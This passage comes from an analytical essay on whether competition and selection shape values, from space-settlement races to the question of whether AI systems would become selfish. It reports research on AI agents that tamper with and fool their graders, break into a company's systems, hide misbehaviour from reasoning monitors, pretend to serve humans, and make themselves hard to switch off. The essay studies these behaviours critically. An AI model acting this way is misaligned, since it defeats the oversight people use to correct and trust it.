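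If two groups race under these conditions and each knows the other's plans, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places faster. This favours gathering resources first. In one of his examples, a group with most of the solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it left at once, but it can arrive in 214 if it first collects material from nearby stars. Collecting for less than seven years gains it too little speed, and collecting for more than 40 gives its rival too long a head start.

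More resources eventually stop making a probe faster, because dust, radiation and the speed of light limit its speed. Sandberg calculates that reaching these limits takes very few resources compared with what the settlers can claim, so he doesn't expect fast expansion to waste much. But rivals whose probes already travel at top speed might waste more by launching ever more of them, hoping that one arrives first. Sandberg also warns that settlers need to agree on rules before they lose contact, because nobody could enforce new ones afterwards.

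A civilisation might fix its values even before it begins settling space, by building machines that preserve them. Selection within it would then end, leaving only competition with other civilisations. But the preserved values would be those of whoever held power at the time, including any greed that earlier competition had rewarded.

### Gathering resources for other ends

Shulman's Eudaimonians illustrate that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Someone who wants to build hospitals in a century's time should invest now, just like someone who wants to own everything. Since selection acts on conduct, it favours neither of them while they behave alike. It could therefore fill the world with agents that gather resources without removing generous or contented agents, provided that the generous or contented ones are patient.

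They could afford some generosity. If two fortunes earn the same return and one owner gives away 1% of his wealth each year, his fortune takes about 69 years to halve relative to the other. If he gives away a millionth a year, it takes nearly 700,000 years.

The argument fails in several situations. An impatient agent spends too early, as in Blume and Easley's markets. An agent may also refuse to do something that success requires. One reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* imagined a case where reaching the highest level of technology required covering half of all planets with computer chips. A civilisation that found this intolerable would lose, however patient it was, to one that didn't.

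A kind aim may also take more resources to achieve while competition continues. If rival industries release so much heat that the oceans begin to boil, for example, an agent willing to devote a millionth of its resources to keeping people alive may no longer be able to provide enough shelters. Similarly, a parent can't postpone feeding a child until the family business has beaten its competitors.

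If competition never ends, an agent that saves resources for a later goal never gets to use them for that goal. It behaves like an agent whose only goal is growth, and the world gets no benefit from its real goal. The agent's values may also change while it waits. Selection doesn't remove a generous plan before the agent carries it out, but it doesn't protect the plan from mutation either, so the agent must preserve it in some other way.

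### Ways out of competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how people might end such competition or make it harmless. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad.

Farming is his historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. There was no worldwide authority that could have decided against farming.

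Modern life may make competition seem weaker than it is. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the practices best suited to any one stage of it. Assadi thinks competition could again determine how people live if technology stops improving and populations grow until incomes fall.

He identifies three ways out. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but people don't want. Separate powers could instead agree to restrain themselves. For example, in the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, monitoring each other without any outside authority. Future negotiators might use lie detectors, money held as security, or robots that both sides have built to enforce a treaty. But one side might hide a trick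 in the robots' software. In a 2015 contest about nuclear inspections, the winning program's code looked legitimate to readers but would have accepted fake warheads as real.

The third way out is a strong advantage for defenders, who could then ignore their competitors without losing what they had. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands had this protection until others could reach them by ship. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe should carry groups of galaxies too far apart to attack one another. Shulman's Eudaimonians could compete until they were safe in this way, and then begin the lives they wanted.

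If all three fail, Assadi sees no obvious way to prevent an evolutionary future. Its probability is therefore at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier ways out have failed. Someone who gives each of them a 30% chance of success should put the probability at 0.7³, or about 34%. To get it below 1%, that person would need to give each one at least a 79% chance. These figures assume that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to machines first.

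Assadi also discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Such systems could help a civilisation keep its values, because they need not age or die, and their owners could restore an earlier version if the systems' goals drifted. Some writers expect these systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi is less confident, because the code of large neural networks may be as hard to understand as a brain.

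Assadi suggests that promoting agreements between separate powers may be more promising than trying to create a world government. A world government might become a tyranny, and with no freer country for comparison, its subjects might not know that anything better was possible. It could also stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

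## Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Companies already replace their AI systems every few months. They copy what worked in the last version, change some of it and drop what customers don't use. The novelist Samuel Butler speculated in 1863 that machines might evolve to rule over people, and Bostrom and Hanson later applied selection to copied minds and space settlers. The present debate began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

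### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at the expense of humans, whatever it intends. By this standard, a program that takes over a worker's job is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AI, because this reduces human control. Both uses are broader than the evolutionary sense, since a worker who loses a job to a program may still have just as many children. They make it easier to conclude that selection would make AI selfish, but they also make that conclusion less alarming, because a tractor that replaces farm workers would count as selfish too.

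AI systems plausibly meet Lewontin's conditions. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, so developers build many variants. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. Some systems also spread faster than others, as some web browsers did. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and failed to display many websites, and Microsoft then built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

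A system can spread because it is accurate or efficient, but some harmful traits also help. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and other companies to copy it. Whether it does better depends on how often regulators catch it and how much they fine the company. A system that has made itself hard to switch off will also outlast one that people can easily remove.

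Hendrycks doubts that careful developers can prevent this on their own, because less careful ones will outcompete them. In his military example, commanders may use autonomous weapons despite estimating a 10% chance of losing control of them, because they expect certain defeat if only the enemy uses them.

He also expects selection on AI to be extremely fast, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But if a generation is one cycle of training and release, it lasts about three months to a year. At that rate, a type with a 1% advantage would need roughly 170 to 700 years to grow from one in a thousand to half the population. With a 10% advantage, it would need 18 to 73 years. A model that most new customers choose can reach that share much sooner, but selection can act within hours or days only if systems copy and modify themselves without waiting for people to approve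 each version.

Kinship, repeated dealings and competition between groups all restrain selfishness in animals, but Hendrycks argues that none of them would protect humans from advanced AI. AI systems would gain little from trading favours with us, just as people gain little from cooperating with ravens. Kinship wouldn't help, because we are more closely related to cows than to AI, and we don't treat cows well. A group of AI systems would also outcompete a group that included humans if the humans contributed nothing. All three mechanisms might instead lead AI systems to cooperate with one another against us. Hendrycks also wouldn't rely on intelligent systems becoming moral, because that would require moral truths to exist, to favour humans and to govern what the systems do.

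Hendrycks proposes several layers of protection, since each has flaws. Developers can give systems better objectives, though this is difficult. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent learned to circle three targets for points and never finished the course. Hendrycks suggests having a system simulate a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Developers can also add an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks harmful actions. They can also inspect a system's inner workings in case it behaves well only during tests.

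For conflicts between systems, he proposes regulation and an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of AI systems and humans that would stop any one system from seizing power. The alliance would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its AI members colluded against humans.

### Breeding for usefulness

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen, who had also doubted Clark's theory of economic growth, asked why Hendrycks had offered no formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

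Cowen wanted any model to include two ways that people influence AI systems. People reproduce and recommend the systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please us, at least for a while. People can also reward systems for results, as a firm's owner rewards a manager, and may stop investing in systems that shirk.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop a reply similar to Cowen's first point. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it determines which traits selection favours.

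They consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. AI development also differs from natural evolution because engineers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, redesign large parts at once and can partly predict the results.

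Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that kill most effectively. Breeders can also produce harmful traits by accident. For example, they may choose hens that live long and find that those hens attack their cage mates. Likewise, the researchers who selected simulated learners for high scores ended up with some that were never satisfied.

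The same could happen in a market, where a company picks the agent that earns it the most and other people suffer the harm. Boudry and Friederich argue that ruthless competition between companies need not make their products selfish, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. The aviation comparison favours their argument because a crash kills the airline's own customers. Companies have less reason to remove a fault that harms only outsiders, unless the law makes them pay for it.

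A system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a motive to do this must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to produce it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. They are right that deception doesn't explain the trait's origin, but selfishness could first appear by accident during training. If tests then caught only the systems that hid it badly, developers would go on to copy the rest.

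Boudry and Friederich think blind selection could return if AI systems "go feral". This would require systems to copy themselves without human supervision, vary from copy to copy, and compete for resources such as money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

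### Pleasing people and helping them

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gives a simpler reassurance, quoted in the online essay *the selfish machine*. He argues that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion and cites Boudry and Friederich in support. A living thing must constantly obtain food and repair itself, and its ancestors survived because they had a drive to do so. A language model has no such drive and just stops if the electricity fails. In Heylighen's view, people select AI for usefulness, which makes it the opposite of selfish and dominant.

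The missing drive matters less than Heylighen suggests, because selection acts on what a thing does. Like the defective mitochondria in bread mould, an AI system could spread without any wish to continue, by being hard to remove.

Heylighen acknowledges that selection for usefulness tends to make systems sycophantic, and chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions and even suicide. People can select only for what makes them keep using a system, which may be flattery. A chatbot that keeps a user by encouraging a delusion is submissive in Heylighen's sense, but it is also selfish in Hendrycks's sense because it spreads at the user's expense.

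### A model in which AI needs human help

A formal model of the kind Cowen wanted appeared in November 2026. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) divide AI into "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a standard model. Instances that share an inherited policy form a lineage. Instances earn resources, such as revenue, which pay for more instances in the next generation.

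A "self-directed" instance puts everything it earns into replication. An "aligned" instance spends a fraction c of what it earns on a service to humans, such as public health. A lineage's policy is the share f of its instances that are aligned. No system in the model needs to care about humans or want to spread.

If that were all, self-directed lineages would always win, because they grow faster. Even if the services made humanity richer and better able to support AI, every lineage would share that benefit, including those that had contributed nothing.

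Selection can favour aligned systems because all the instances in a lineage depend on the same software and infrastructure. In each generation, a shared failure affects them all with probability p. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help.

Suppose an unaligned instance normally leaves two successors and an aligned one leaves 1.8. After a failure, humans restore all the aligned instances and only those, and each restored instance leaves one successor. The table shows lineages over 20 generations that include one failure.

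| Aligned share | Successors per instance in a normal generation | Successors per instance in a failure | Final size (fully aligned lineage = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1 |

The self-directed lineage grows fastest until the failure destroys it. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage can't recover from a total loss. The fully aligned lineage survives the failure best but grows more slowly in the other 19 generations. An aligned share of 10% gives too little protection, but lineages with shares of 25% to 75% end up larger than either the self-directed or the fully aligned one.

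If humans help only after failures, the aligned share with the fastest long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A)/(2s − 1)

where A is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of the human ability to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, the best share is 1. It applies only when s is above one half. When humans restore both kinds of instance equally, selection never favours alignment.

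In the example, p is 0.05, c is 0.1 and A is zero, so perfect targeting gives a best share of 50%. If humans target with 90% accuracy, it falls to 38%, and at 80% it is only 18%. Selection favours some alignment only if

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

which here means an accuracy above about 74%. If failures struck once in 50 generations instead of once in 20, humans would need an accuracy of about 86%. They would need 84% in the original example if the lineage could restore itself a fifth as well as humans could. Once it could do so about 53% as well, even perfect targeting would not help.

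Humans can also reward aligned instances in normal times. If B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield, selection favours complete alignment when

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao compare this with Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. At 80% accuracy, a reward of about 17% would be enough to offset a service that takes 10% of an instance's resources. This weakens Hendrycks's argument from kinship, since people don't have to be related to AI systems if they can reliably reward the helpful ones.

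### How the arrangement could break down

Selection can gradually remove the conditions that favour alignment. A lineage might spend resources on repairing itself instead of on serving humans. With the numbers in the example and perfect targeting, each unit of resources spent on service earns ten units of restoration after a failure. If the lineage's own repair technology restored more than ten units for each unit spent, selection would eliminate alignment completely. A growing AI population could also dilute human help until serving humans was no longer worthwhile.

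Humans might also stop choosing which AI systems to help. Judging the systems takes effort, and people who don't do it may still benefit from the aligned ones. If everyone benefits equally, selection among humans works against those who judge. If those who judge get some extra benefit, judging can survive, but it may die out unless enough people do it from the start.

Humans may not survive even if some AI is aligned. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned AI instances help the human population grow and self-directed ones shrink it. They ran 1,000 simulations in which AI could restore itself and only the timing of failures differed. In 52% of them, the aligned share rose enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. Early failures helped because they slowed the growth of AI while humans increased their capacity to restore it. If AI depended entirely on humans for restoration,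 it could not drive them to extinction in this model, because the AI population collapsed as the human population fell.

Stronger control doesn't always help either. Suppose humans block some of the successors of any instance they judge to be self-directed, but misjudge one instance in ten. Serving humans takes 10% of an instance's resources, pretending to serve them takes 15%, and escaping their control takes 20%. Genuine service does best only if humans block between about 12% and 56% of those successors. Open self-direction does better below that range. Pretending does better above it, because genuinely helpful instances lose too many successors when humans misjudge them.

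Alignment that humans impose in this way can fade once humans lose control. If humans then help all systems equally, and fully aligned systems use 5% of their resources to serve humans, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations. The population can take much longer to reach its new long-run mixture. In three simulated cases, the median time ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations.

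### How far the model answers Cowen

Lo and Zhao provide the formal model Cowen asked for, and it includes human choices about which AI systems to support, but it only partly covers his first point. The model's instances already earn revenue, presumably by being useful to customers, and aligned and self-directed instances earn the same before the aligned ones pay for their service. "Alignment" here therefore means providing an extra public benefit, and a self-directed instance could be an excellent product. The model doesn't test whether customers who choose useful products also end up choosing harmless ones, which is the central question about domestication.

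Lo and Zhao's model covers Hendrycks's second point less well. Humans in the model reward and penalise AI systems, but the systems don't respond to the terms of a contract. The model also leaves out competing companies, which Hendrycks's argument depends on. Lo and Zhao list this omission as a limitation.

The advantage of a mixed policy also depends on instances acting independently. If every copy in a lineage made the same choice at the same time, the lineage would have no mix of behaviours to protect it, and selection would usually favour either complete alignment or complete self-direction. Researchers can't yet estimate the main quantities well, so Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

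### Selection, training and planning

AI systems already do some of what Hendrycks predicted. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the test isn't evidence of selection among AI systems, because the agents didn't inherit this behaviour from earlier agents that had left more copies by cheating.

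The same caution applies to simulations in which language models compete for scarce food or money. To test for selection, researchers would have to give agents different policies, copy each agent in proportion to what it gathered, and check whether the greedier policies spread over many generations. Without copying and inheritance, a simulation shows only how a model behaves when resources are scarce.

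Training may also explain such behaviour. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning with evolution because both strengthen what succeeds and weaken what fails. In reinforcement learning, the selection is among one system's responses, and it can go wrong even when no system escapes human control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. They developed this unwanted trait even though the researchers controlled the training throughout, much as a breeder controls mating.

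Language models may also copy greed from people. They learn from human writing, and Heylighen expects this to teach them ordinary ethics, because most authors condemn murder and theft. But he also describes human history as full of wars, coups and poisonings, and people have written about those at length. A model that grabs resources in a simulation may be imitating people, whose habits natural selection may have shaped.

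A single system might also seek power because it works out that power would help it reach its goal, whatever that goal is. Writers on AI call this idea instrumental convergence. Boudry and Friederich set it aside as a separate argument, while Hendrycks combines it with selection. He expects systems to protect themselves partly because they can't achieve their goals once switched off, and partly because systems that don't protect themselves will disappear.

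This kind of planning doesn't require rivals, inheritance or generations, so it could appear in the first system capable of it. People could prevent blind selection by keeping control over which systems get copied, but a system might still plan to gain power. A system with modest goals might never seek power, but more aggressive rivals could displace it.

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence because no system could calculate every way to gain power or remove every obstacle. He points out that even a chess game has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 while examining only a tiny fraction of them. A system can likewise work out that more money would help without listing everything that could go wrong.

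His other, stronger objection is that a language model chooses steps that seem plausible given human writing, so a model told to make paperclips would never suggest using people as raw material. But people also consider raising money, gaining access to more computers and winning over allies to be plausible steps.
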